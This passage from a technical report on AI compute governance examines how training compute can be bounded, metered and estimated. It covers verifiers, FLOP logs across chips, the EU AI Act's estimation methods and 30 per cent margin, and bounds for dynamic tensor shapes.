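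A component called the verifier enforces the rules before a program runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, it first rejects loops and unreachable code. It then simulates every possible path through the program, tracking the range of values each register could hold, and skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case. This analysis can itself take too long, so the verifier explores at most a million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

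Developers wanted longer programs, and the rules have loosened over time. Since 2019, the verifier has accepted ordinary loops if it can follow them to the end, one iteration at a time. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, notes that even modest nested loops can use up the million-instruction limit, and is working on a way to verify them without stepping through each iteration. Programmers can already call a helper function, bpf_loop, which runs a piece of code up to about 8 million times. According to the eBPF Docs, the helper guarantees that the loop will end, so the verifier does not have to check each iteration.

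The eBPF verifier's guarantee that a program will terminate can be very weak. At the Linux Plumbers Conference in 2023, Raj Sahu showed a program with a loop of 1,000 iterations, each running an inner loop of 100,000. The verifier accepted it, and it ran for about two minutes. Two nested loops at the maximum length would make 70 trillion calls, which would take more than two years at the same pace. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, concludes that the guarantee does not protect systems from extremely long-running programs. It proposes estimating a program's running time before loading it, and cutting the program short while it runs by skipping its time-consuming operations. LWN also raises the option of a watchdog that kills slow programs.

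Ethereum's users added static analysis to its existing meter, and researchers want eBPF, which already relies on static analysis, to have a meter too. For AI chips, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) includes both from the start, listing a maximum FLOP count from the computation graph and performance counters that operate during the run.

### What a budget check proves

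Metering also makes it possible to prove that a program stays within a budget B. Any program can be given a variable called "used" that starts at zero. Before each operation, the program looks up the amount of work c that the operation requires. If used + c is greater than B, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds c to "used" and runs the operation.

The variable "used" starts at zero and is only ever set to values of at most B, so it never exceeds B. If the work listed for each operation is at least the work it actually does, the total work never exceeds "used" and is therefore at most B. This argument does not depend on what the program computes, how many loops it has or whether its author is honest. If the meter can check only after each operation, the total may exceed B, but by no more than the work of one operation.

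The check also forces the program to stop, provided that every operation uses at least one unit. The remaining allowance is then a whole number that falls with each operation and cannot go below zero. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) uses gas in this way to prove that contracts terminate, even when they call other contracts whose code is unknown. *Preventing Out-of-Gas Exceptions by Typing* (2024) points out that termination is not trivial to prove even with gas. A loop containing only operations that use no gas, for instance, would never exhaust the allowance.

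The drawback is that the program may stop before it finishes. Let C(x) be the work that the original program needs for an input x, and let B be the budget. If the meter charges exact costs, the metered program finishes on x only when C(x) ≤ B. Proving that it will finish on every permitted input means proving that C(x) ≤ B for all of them, which is the static bound that the meter was supposed to make unnecessary. Without that proof, the meter guarantees only that the program will stay within the budget, not that the budget is large enough. *Preventing Out-of-Gas Exceptions by Typing* presents a type system that prevents programs from running out of budget, but it does not allow recursive function calls.

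The weaker guarantee is enough for a regulator who only wants a cap. A compiler could insert the budget checks, and a cost certificate could then show that no path through the program avoids them and that no other code can change the counter. This works even if nobody knows a loop's trip count.

The checks can also be far apart if a static bound covers the work between them. For the example transformer, with a million tokens per step, the earlier bound of 46.5 billion FLOPs per token comes to 4.65 × 10^16 FLOPs per step. The meter then needs only one addition and one comparison per step. With a budget of 4.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, it would stop training after about 1.01 million steps, even if the Python loop around the graph would have continued. Because the bound is slightly loose, the run might stop about 1 per cent early.

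### What stopping does to a training run

When an Ethereum contract runs out of gas, its work is lost and the gas must still be paid for. A training run that is stopped can keep most of its work, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and the optimiser's state from which training can resume. With Adam and four-byte numbers, a checkpoint of the example transformer takes up about 79 gigabytes, since it stores three numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself and its two running averages. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a run that stops near its millionth step loses at most 0.1 per cent of its work.

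The last checkpoint is also a working model. It is usually worse than a model from a run planned for that length, because developers tend to shrink the optimiser's step size towards the end of training, and an abort cuts that phase off. But the developer can still use it, or apply for a larger allowance and carry on. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls for a hard cap of 10^27 FLOPs on the computation behind any AI output. It also describes a version of metering in which stopping is routine. A regulator would license a limited amount of training or inference at a time, and the developer would need new permission once it was used up. With small allowances, the regulator could halt a project at almost any point by not renewing the licence.

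With checkpoints, aborting a training run loses little work, but they also make a cap easier to evade. If the counter resets when training resumes, a developer can reach any total by restarting often enough. The count therefore has to stay with the model, including when the model moves between chips.

### Declaring operations as they happen

Dynamic declaration, the design that Petrie and Aarne recommend, keeps a record of the work that goes into a model. The developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The security processor checks the declaration and adds the operation to a log. From time to time, the system checks that the graph built up in the log still complies with the rules for the whole workload.

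Petrie and Aarne prefer dynamic declaration to static declaration mainly because a static graph cannot describe in advance a model such as a mixture of experts, where each token determines which few parts of the network process it. They also mention the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which limit what anyone can determine about programs in general by analysing their code. They are unsure how much these limits matter for AI workloads, but a log avoids the issue because it only has to record the branch the program took. They expect dynamic declaration to reveal less to outsiders than a manual audit would, and to be harder to fool than software that guesses what a chip is doing from usage patterns. They also think it needs more research than the other options.

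Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes about 1 kilobyte to describe, so a chip's log grows by about 10 kilobytes per second. If 100,000 chips work on one model, their combined log grows by 1 gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes per day. With a million chips, it grows by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write.

The estimate of ten kernels per second looks low. At its peak rate, an A100 could multiply one sequence by a feed-forward matrix of the example transformer in under 2 milliseconds, or more than 500 times per second. Larger batches would mean fewer, longer kernels, and a training step repeats the same operations so regularly that the log should compress well. Even so, the uncompressed log could easily be ten times larger than estimated. At either size, no single device could store and check the whole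 log for a large cluster, so the chips would have to share the checking or keep only a summary.

### A FLOP log across many chips

For a cap on total arithmetic, the summary can be small. Petrie and Aarne's design uses an "interlock", a component that all data must pass through on its way into or out of a chip. They assume each interlock can count the FLOPs on its own chip, for example from performance counters or the kernels the chip runs. Combining the counts is the hard part, because the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so each result may depend on work by thousands of other chips.

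The scheme works as follows:

1. Each chip powers down and restarts, which clears any stored data.
2. Its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

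The total for a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Petrie and Aarne explain why a single running total would not work with an example of two chips, here called A and B. Chip A does 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. Separate counts prevent the error:

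| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

When the result comes back, A finds its own count of 2,000 in the attached log. This matches the count A already has, so A includes it only once, and the total is 3,000. If the two counts differed, A would keep the higher one, because a session's count never falls and the higher count therefore includes the work behind the lower one. If A now did 500 more FLOPs and sent the result to B, B would replace 2,000 with 2,500 and reach a total of 3,500.

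Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier, 12 for the count, and one bit to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data. Twelve bytes are ample for the count, since they can hold values up to 7.9 × 10^28. For a million sources, the log takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne regard as insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically send one another. The log's size would matter more for short, frequent messages, because sending it takes about a quarter of a millisecond even at 128 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

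If a chip sends the log at the start of a long transfer and keeps calculating while the data goes out, the later data may depend on FLOPs that the log leaves out. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the count in advance and halting the transfer if the chip exceeds it. The resulting error does not build up as data passes from chip to chip, because the recipients keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

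When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate with the detailed log. A checkpoint could include such a certificate, so a resumed run could continue the old count instead of starting from zero.

This log measures the work that could have influenced a particular result, not all the work in the cluster. If two groups of chips work separately and each uses 60 per cent of the limit, both are within it, but a result that combined their work would be at 120 per cent. To enforce the limit, an interlock would have to add up the work in the merged log before accepting the data, and refuse the data if the total was over. The log can also miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating training data, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

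### Objections to relying on a meter

A compute cap doesn't work if someone falsifies the meter, and the chip's owner often has the most to gain from doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates compute quotas enforced by firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip and the security processor together in an enclosure that erases their secret keys if someone tries to open it. The system could then certify that a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOPs without revealing the exact figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a separate security processor is easier to protect physically but becomes a single point of failure. It also notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips already count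 FLOPs and that extra logic could set a maximum according to a licence, although this cap would be only as accurate as the chip's counters.

Ethereum does not have to trust any one meter because many computers run the same program and compare results. Doing this for a large training run would be too expensive. A static proof depends on trusted hardware too, but only to run the declared graph, whereas a meter must also count correctly throughout the run.

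The meter's prices can also be wrong. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that gas prices for creating and accessing stored data last changed in 2021, and the amount of stored data has grown significantly since. A planned upgrade raises these prices to match the real work. When the foundation replayed past transactions under the new prices, most were unaffected, but some ran out of gas at their original limits and a few failed even with much higher ones. The foundation has since postponed the upgrade on one of its test networks, where it was due on 26 October 2026, and has not set a new date. A FLOP meter would have the same problem whenever a new chip or operator made its cost table out of date. If the table undercounted the work in an operation, developers would have a reason to use more of it.

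A cap on arithmetic also does not limit memory or model size. A program can fill a chip's memory with hardly any arithmetic, and a huge model can train for only a few steps. Each resource needs its own limit. Ethereum charges for working memory at a rate that rises with the amount used. According to jonaprieto's tutorial *Gas*, 1,000 words of 32 bytes cost 4,953 gas, and 10,000 words cost 225,312. At those prices, a single call with a million gas can use at most about 700 kilobytes of memory. The planned upgrade will also meter the creation of permanent data separately.

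On an AI chip, a memory meter would track how much memory is in use at each moment and refuse any request that would push the total over the limit. The chip's physical capacity already sets such a limit, and programs that need more fail with an out-of-memory error. The parameter count does not need a meter if the developer declares the parameters' shapes before the run.

Finally, data from outside the metered system may come from computation that the meter never counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording the amount of such data and a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that an auditor can later vouch for where it came from. Alternatively, the system could delay the data. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOPs per run and a delay of three months before each restart, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. Neither measure recovers the missing count. An audit depends on the auditor's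 judgement, and a delay only slows the developer down. A static proof has the same gap, because a graph specifies the shape of its input data but not how much computation went into producing it.

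## The case for an estimate with a stated error

The technology to limit a large training run with proofs or meters has yet to be built. An estimate needs only a few figures that developers already keep, and it is enough for the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to estimate this total by any method. The provider must judge, as best it can, that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty.

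One reason for the margin is that providers may need a figure before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOPs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) expect developers to have a reliable estimate once they commit chips to the run, at most two weeks before it starts. The uncertainty is still very high three to twelve months before the start.

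Greater precision may also be of little use, because the European Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. A small error in the FLOP count therefore does not necessarily determine how the law treats a model.

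The guidelines appear unchanged as of early December 2026. Their official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is still dated 18 July 2025. A newsletter from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the content of the 2025 text, so the dates are probably a mistake. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

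### Two ways to estimate training compute

The guidelines' annex describes two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the time the chips spent on training:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of the peak rate that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

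One of the annex's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, which it calls Model B. Training took 200,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA A100s. The European Commission assumes a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which gives

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOPs

The annex rounds this to 10^23, which is also the threshold above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose. Before rounding, Model B is 8 per cent over that threshold, but that result depends on an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI suggests assuming 40 per cent for networks other than large language models, which would put Model B at 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

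The architecture-based method multiplies the operations in one full pass by the number of passes, like the earlier count for the example transformer. For some large, dense transformers, the annex also allows a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is two FLOPs per parameter for the forward pass plus four for the backward pass. The annex's Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives

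6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs

### Testing the shortcut on the example transformer

The example transformer has 6,573,522,944 parameters, so the 6PD shortcut gives 39.4 billion FLOPs per token. The exact count of its matrix multiplications was 45.9 billion. The shortcut is lower only because it omits the attention scores and weighted sums, which involve no parameters.

Over both passes, the omitted work per token is

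3 × 4 × sequence length × width × layers

At 4,096 tokens, this comes to 12 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 32, or 6.4 billion FLOPs. The count grows in proportion to the sequence length, while the shortcut's figure stays the same. It roughly halves if the computation skips later tokens, as causal attention permits.

| Sequence length | Attention computed | 6P (billion FLOPs per token) | Attention (billion) | Total (billion) | Excess over 6P |
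|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | All pairs of tokens | 39.4 | 6.4 | 45.9 | 16% |
| 4,096 | Causal pairs only | 39.4 | 3.2 | 42.7 | 8% |
| 32,768 | All pairs of tokens | 39.4 | 51.5 | 91.0 | 131% |
| 32,768 | Causal pairs only | 39.4 | 25.8 | 65.2 | 65% |

At 4,096 tokens, the shortcut's error is well within the 30 per cent margin. At 32,768 tokens, the shortcut omits more than half of the work if the program compares all pairs of tokens, and about 40 per cent if the program skips comparisons with later tokens. The error passes 30 per cent at roughly 7,500 tokens without skipping and 15,000 with it.

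For this model, 6PD is a lower bound on the arithmetic, because every parameter is used in a multiplication for every token and attention adds more. It can therefore be used to prove that a run exceeds a threshold, but not that it stays below one.

### Footnote 13 and the width of the model

The annex restricts the shortcut to large models. Footnote 13 defines these as models with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context, so that attention adds a negligible amount of arithmetic. At 32,768 tokens, the threshold is 2,731 parameters, fewer than the 4,096 in a single 64-by-64 matrix. The example transformer has 2.4 million times as many parameters as the threshold, yet the shortcut misses a large part of its arithmetic.

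The annex cites *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) for the shortcut itself. That paper has a similar condition about a different quantity. It leaves attention out of its formula because the width of its models was much larger than one twelfth of the context length.

The algebra supports the condition on width. Let n be the sequence length, w the width and L the number of layers. In a transformer with the same proportions as the example, each layer has 4w² parameters for attention and 8w² for the feed-forward part, so the layers have 12Lw² parameters in total. The shortcut gives 6 × 12Lw² = 72Lw² FLOPs per token, ignoring the vocabulary table. It omits 12nwL. The ratio of the omitted work to the estimate is

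12nwL ÷ 72Lw² = n ÷ 6w

or n ÷ 12w with causal skipping. The number of layers cancels out, leaving only the sequence length and the width. Footnote 13 appears to have put the parameter count where the width should be.

The parameter count alone can't determine whether the estimate's error is within the margin. Suppose a second model has 128 layers of width 2,048 instead of 32 layers of width 4,096. Its layers have the same number of parameters, 6,442,450,944, but attention takes twice as much arithmetic. At 4,096 tokens, without skipping, the omitted work rises from about 17 per cent of the estimate for the layers to 33 per cent, which is outside the margin.

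The width also has to be much larger than one twelfth of the context length. If it is only one twelfth, attention with skipping takes as much arithmetic as all the layers' matrices together, so the shortcut gives only half of the total. To keep the omission below 30 per cent, the width must be at least n ÷ 3.6 with skipping, or n ÷ 1.8 without. A provider who relied on footnote 13 when training on long documents could be far outside the margin without noticing.

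The shortcut works well for very wide models that train mostly on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues compare it with a detailed count for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6 per cent. About 95 per cent of the training used sequences of around 8,000 tokens, and the rest used sequences of 131,000. With the average of these lengths as n and the model's width of 16,384 as w, the formula n ÷ 12w predicts an omission of about 7 per cent, close to the difference they found.

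### Strengths and limits of the two methods

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulators. It works for any training technique because it starts from chip time and doesn't require a description of every operation. It also reveals less about the model's design, and a cloud company could help confirm the figures.

But chip time does not show how many FLOPs each part of the training used, which is a problem if the law excludes some activities from the count. The method also can't cover chips that the developer has no access to, such as those running a model it rents from another company over the internet. The peak rate can be uncertain too, because it depends on the number format. A chip typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If programs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues advise using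 the peak rate of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

The architecture-based method can give a figure before training starts and break it down by training phase. But it needs the model's size and the amount of training data, which many developers treat as trade secrets. Someone also has to understand every phase well enough to write a formula for it. A formula based on parameters alone fails for networks that use the same parameters many times on one input, as image-recognition networks often do.

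Using both methods gives a weak check on each. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 ± 0.68 across 23 estimates, and they cite earlier work in which the largest difference was a factor of two. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both be within 30 per cent of the truth. But if they differ by a factor of more than about 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7), at least one must be off by more than 30 per cent.

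Close agreement between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can also be misleading. Developers often state utilisation as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations given by the model's formula, divided by the number the chips could perform at their peak rate in the same time. If a provider puts its own MFU into the hardware-based formula, the peak rate and the duration cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate. Any error in the model's formula then appears in both figures.

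Erben and colleagues propose combining the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOPs and the other 1.3 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold for systemic risk, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just over it. They stress that neither method gives the true amount of compute, partly because compilers and drivers change what the chip does, and they suggest that rules allow a margin of error.

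### When the margin decides the outcome

If a provider reports an estimate E and the 30 per cent margin holds, the true total lies between 0.7E and 1.3E. The error does not affect the outcome if both ends of this range fall on the same side of the threshold. For a threshold T, the outcome is uncertain when E is between T ÷ 1.3 and T ÷ 0.7, or from 77 to 143 per cent of T. For the systemic-risk threshold, the uncertain range is 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOPs.

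Llama 3.1 405B is far above this band. Even if the shortcut's figure were 30 per cent too high, the true total would be 2.7 × 10^25, and the same obligations would apply. Model A is just below the corresponding band for the 10^23 threshold, since 1.3 times its estimate is 9.8 × 10^22. Two of the eight models in the annex fall inside that band: Model B and a 600-million-parameter language model estimated at 1.3 × 10^23.

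The example transformer would also fall inside it after training on 2.3 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The shortcut gives 9.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is below the threshold. A full count of the matrix multiplications gives 1.06 × 10^23, which is above it, or 9.8 × 10^22, which is below it, if the program skips attention to later tokens. The shortcut's error is within the permitted margin in either case, so the provider could use it to conclude that its model is not general-purpose and that it need not prepare the technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data that the Act requires for such models.

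A regulator would struggle to catch a provider who exploited this. Erben and colleagues suggest treating an implausibly large discrepancy between the two methods, such as more than a factor of ten, as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that ordinary differences of up to a factor of two make fraud harder to identify. Cross-checking can therefore expose very large errors, but not a report that is 20 per cent too low.

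The annex does not state which end of the range a provider should compare with the threshold. If the rule used the upper end, 1.3E, no breach would go undetected because of a permitted error, but some models whose actual compute was below the threshold would face obligations. Another option would be to accept a rough estimate when the threshold lies outside the range and require a detailed count when it lies inside. A detailed count would be a small burden for a dense transformer with fixed shapes, since the graph already gives a tight bound. The 30 per cent margin is easier to defend for a run whose sequence lengths vary or whose operations depend on the data.

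## Whether a bound survives changing tensor shapes

The proof for a fixed graph started from declared input shapes, but most AI programs accept inputs of many sizes, so one graph can stand for thousands of workloads. A static bound can still cover all of them if the developer declares a maximum size for each dimension. Such a bound is sound, but it can be several times higher than the amount of arithmetic the program usually does.

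### Where changing shapes come from

Text varies in length, and batches vary in size. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* mentions the last batch in a pass through the training data, which is smaller than the others. Images differ in height and width. Many image models cut a picture into 16 × 16 pixel patches and treat each one as a token, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens and a 448 × 448 image gives 784. When a model generates text, the sequence grows with each new token, and its final length depends on when the generation loop stops.

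Except for generated text, these sizes are known as soon as the input arrives, before any arithmetic begins. For a few operators, the output size can't be known without looking at the values in a tensor. The usual example is "nonzero", which returns the positions of all entries that are not zero.

PyTorch does not support inputs whose number of dimensions changes, because real deep-learning programs rarely need this. According to PyTorch's *programming_model.md*, parameters in an exported graph always have static shapes, so the parameter count is the same for every input.

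### A formula in place of a number

An analysis tool can give an unknown dimension a name and carry the name through the graph using the same shape rules as before. Multiplying a tensor of shape (seq, 4096) by a matrix of shape (4096, 16384) gives a result of shape (seq, 16384), and the operation count is an expression containing "seq".

yobx's *Computation Cost Inference* describes a tool that does this for ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. For each operator, the tool returns a number if the shapes are fixed and a formula if they are symbolic. It returns nothing if it does not support the operator or cannot work out the shapes. The documentation's sample code counts these missing results as zero when it adds up the total, which can make the total too low, as with PyTorch's counter.

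yobx's *Symbolic Cost of a Model* applies the tool to a single attention head. Each of the two matrix products costs 2 × batch × d_head × seq², where d_head is the width of the head. With two sequences of 64 tokens and a head width of 64, the whole block comes to 2,146,304 FLOPs.

One layer of the example transformer has an equally short formula. Let b be the number of sequences in a batch and n the number of tokens in each.

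By the earlier counts, the layer's weight matrices cost 402,653,184 × bn FLOPs in the forward pass, and its attention scores and weighted sums cost 16,384 × bn². Its matrix multiplications therefore cost

F(b, n) = 16,384 × bn × (24,576 + n)

A single sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 1.92 trillion FLOPs. Training triples every figure below without changing the ratios between them.

### Substituting the largest sizes

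Suppose the developer declares that a batch will have at most 32 sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. Putting these maxima into the formula gives F(32, 4,096), or 61.6 trillion FLOPs. This is a sound bound because F is monotonic: b and n are positive, and the formula only adds and multiplies them, so increasing either one cannot lower the result. For any permitted batch,

F(b, n) ≤ F(32, n) ≤ F(32, 4,096)

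The argument extends to a whole graph if a larger input never reduces the output size given by any operation's shape rule or the resource use given by its formula. The total is then a sum of terms that never fall as the graph's inputs grow.

Substitution can fail when a formula contains a subtraction. yobx's attention example shows how one can arise. The original graph multiplies the queries and the keys by constants before combining them, and an optimisation replaces these two steps with one multiplication of the scores afterwards. The saving is

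batch × seq × (2 × d_head − seq)

In the example, this is 8,192 FLOPs, or 0.38 per cent. But if the example transformer has 32 heads of width 128, the saving for one head and one sequence peaks at 16,384 FLOPs at 128 tokens and is negative beyond 256. At 4,096 tokens, the optimisation adds 15.7 million FLOPs. Substituting only the maximum length would miss the largest saving. The extra work is tiny compared with the matrix products, but it could still push a program over an exact count certified before the optimisation.

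A branch that depends on size can also break monotonicity. Suppose a layer of the example transformer uses full attention for sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and for longer sequences lets each token attend to only 512 others. Substituting a declared maximum of 4,200 tokens gives 1.73 trillion FLOPs for one sequence, but a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 1.92 trillion. The analysis has to bound each branch separately and take the larger result.

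Software can bound many formulas that are not monotonic, but the bounds are looser. In PyTorch 2.6, *value_ranges.py* has separate rules for increasing and decreasing functions. For a function of two variables that may rise or fall with each, the code tries all four combinations of their limits and keeps the lowest and highest results. For n × (256 − n) with n between 1 and 4,096, this rule gives a maximum of 4,096 × 255, or 1,044,480, while the true maximum is 16,384. The rule treats the two factors as unrelated, so it combines n = 4,096 in the first with n = 1 in the second. Older code in Android's source repository returns a range from minus infinity to infinity if it cannot determine whether an expression rises or falls with each variable.

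### Guards and declared ranges

PyTorch's compiler already tracks symbolic sizes. In an example from PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes Core Concepts* (2025), joining a tensor of shape (s0, 5) to itself gives a tensor of shape (2 × s0, 5). Code that branches on a size is harder to handle. By default, the compiler follows the branch that matches the sample input and adds a guard, a condition that later inputs must meet for PyTorch to reuse the compiled graph.

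PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* describes a function that does one calculation for inputs of size 10, another for other sizes up to 30, and a third for anything larger. Calling it with sizes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 produces three graphs. A bound on one graph covers only the inputs that pass that graph's guards. If an input doesn't pass the guards of any existing graph, PyTorch compiles a new one that nobody has checked, so a system that enforces a cap must refuse the input or analyse the new graph before running it.

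Developers also cannot easily predict which guards the compiler will add. In *Backed to Unbacked*, Sakka, Venkataraman and Ren (2026) call guardable shapes "fundamentally unsound" for software such as vLLM, which runs language models and compiles graphs in advance for set ranges of input size. They expect guardless shapes to become the main choice for large-scale work. A developer can use guardless shapes to request a graph for sizes from 0 to 100, and if compilation succeeds, the graph works for the whole range with no hidden conditions, as a certificate based on declared maxima requires. But guardless shapes reduced performance by about 30 per cent on vLLM's models and by up to 85 per cent in a separate test. Sakka and colleagues made closing this gap a main goal for the first half of 2026.

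A declared range also needs enforcement. PyTorch's *dynamic shapes* documents how a developer sets a minimum and maximum for a named dimension when exporting a model. Inside a program, "torch._check(batch_size < 100)" lets the compiler assume that the condition holds and stops the program with an error if it does not, so a bound can safely rely on the condition. TensorFlow's *XlaSetBound* passes a bound to Google's XLA compiler "as a hint", which is not enough for a certificate unless something also rejects larger values.

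StableHLO, a format for passing graphs from frameworks to compilers, can record such limits in a tensor's type. In an example from OpenXLA, the project behind the format, a table has two unknown dimensions, one with a limit of 16 and the other with no limit. Few frameworks support these bounded dimensions. Unbounded ones are much more common, especially in models exported for use with any batch size or sequence length.

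If every unknown size comes from the inputs, StableHLO's tools can fill in the real sizes later and produce an ordinary static graph. In OpenXLA's example, a program that adds 1 to a row of unknown length becomes a program for a row of 16 numbers. A checker could compute an exact count just before execution, once the input's shape is known. This does not bound a whole training run in advance, because the shapes that will occur are not known then. But a meter could add F(b, n) to its tally for each batch instead of the worst case.

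### How loose the bound is

Suppose a batch has eight sequences of 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 and 4,096 tokens, or 11,096 in total. With declared maxima of eight sequences and 4,096 tokens per sequence, the bound for one layer's forward pass is F(8, 4,096), or 15.4 trillion FLOPs. If the program processes each sequence at its own length, the actual total is the sum of F(1, n) over the eight lengths, which is 4.92 trillion FLOPs, less than a third of the bound.

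The excess does not average out over a long run. If every batch looked like this one, a developer with a limit of 10^24 FLOPs could prove compliance only for a run that used at most about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Many programs already do the extra arithmetic to avoid recompiling. JAX compiles a separate program for each new input shape, and compiling a full training step can take several seconds. The standard fix, described in Google's tutorial, is to pad every input to a fixed length with filler and use a mask to ignore the filler in the result. The tutorial's code rejects any input longer than that. Padding makes all the shapes static, so the proof for a fixed graph applies unchanged. Padded to 4,096 tokens, the eight sequences take 15.4 trillion FLOPs. The bound is then exact, but two thirds of the work is wasted because the chip multiplies filler like any other numbers.

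Grouping sequences of similar length reduces the waste. *Handling Dynamic Shapes*, part of the documentation for Intel's Gaudi AI chips, describes a setting that automatically sorts changing shapes into ranges and pads every shape in a range to the same size. With sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, five of the eight sequences go into the smaller group and three into the larger, and the total falls to 7.92 trillion.

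Packing saves more by putting several short sequences end to end in one row, with a mask that stops tokens from attending to other sequences. The sequence of 4,096 tokens fills one row, those of 2,500 and 1,500 share a second, and the other five fit into a third. Even if the program computes attention across each full row before applying the mask, the total is only 5.77 trillion.

| Treatment of the eight sequences | Token positions processed | FLOPs, one layer, forward (trillion) | Ratio to actual cost |
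|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own length | 11,096 | 4.92 | 1.00 |
| Packed into three rows of 4,096 | 12,288 | 5.77 | 1.17 |
| Padded in two groups | 17,408 | 7.92 | 1.61 |
| All padded to 4,096 | 32,768 | 15.39 | 3.13 |
| Worst-case bound | 32,768 | 15.39 | 3.13 |

Packing does not lower the static bound by itself. Another batch of eight might contain only sequences of 4,096 tokens and need eight rows. The developer has to limit the number of tokens in a batch instead of the number of sequences. Let T be this token budget, N the maximum length, and n₁, n₂ and so on the actual lengths. Since no length exceeds N,

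n₁² + n₂² + … ≤ N × (n₁ + n₂ + …) ≤ N × T

and the layer's cost is at most

16,384 × T × (24,576 + N)

With a budget of 12,288 tokens, the bound is 5.77 trillion FLOPs, the same as for the three packed rows. It holds for any mixture of lengths up to 4,096. If batches use the whole budget and no sequence has fewer than 200 tokens, the bound is at most 16 per cent above the actual compute, because the token budget fixes the FLOPs for the weight matrices and only those for attention can vary. Raising the maximum length to 32,768 loosens the bound again, and it can then be 2.3 times the actual compute.

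A token budget also works with padding. Intel Gaudi suggests setting the batch size to the maximum number of words divided by the sentence length. A budget of 32,768 tokens would then allow 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens or 163 of 200. A bound based only on the separate maxima of batch size b and sequence length n would have to cover 163 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 314 trillion FLOPs. Adding the constraint that b × n cannot exceed 32,768 lowers the bound to 15.4 trillion.

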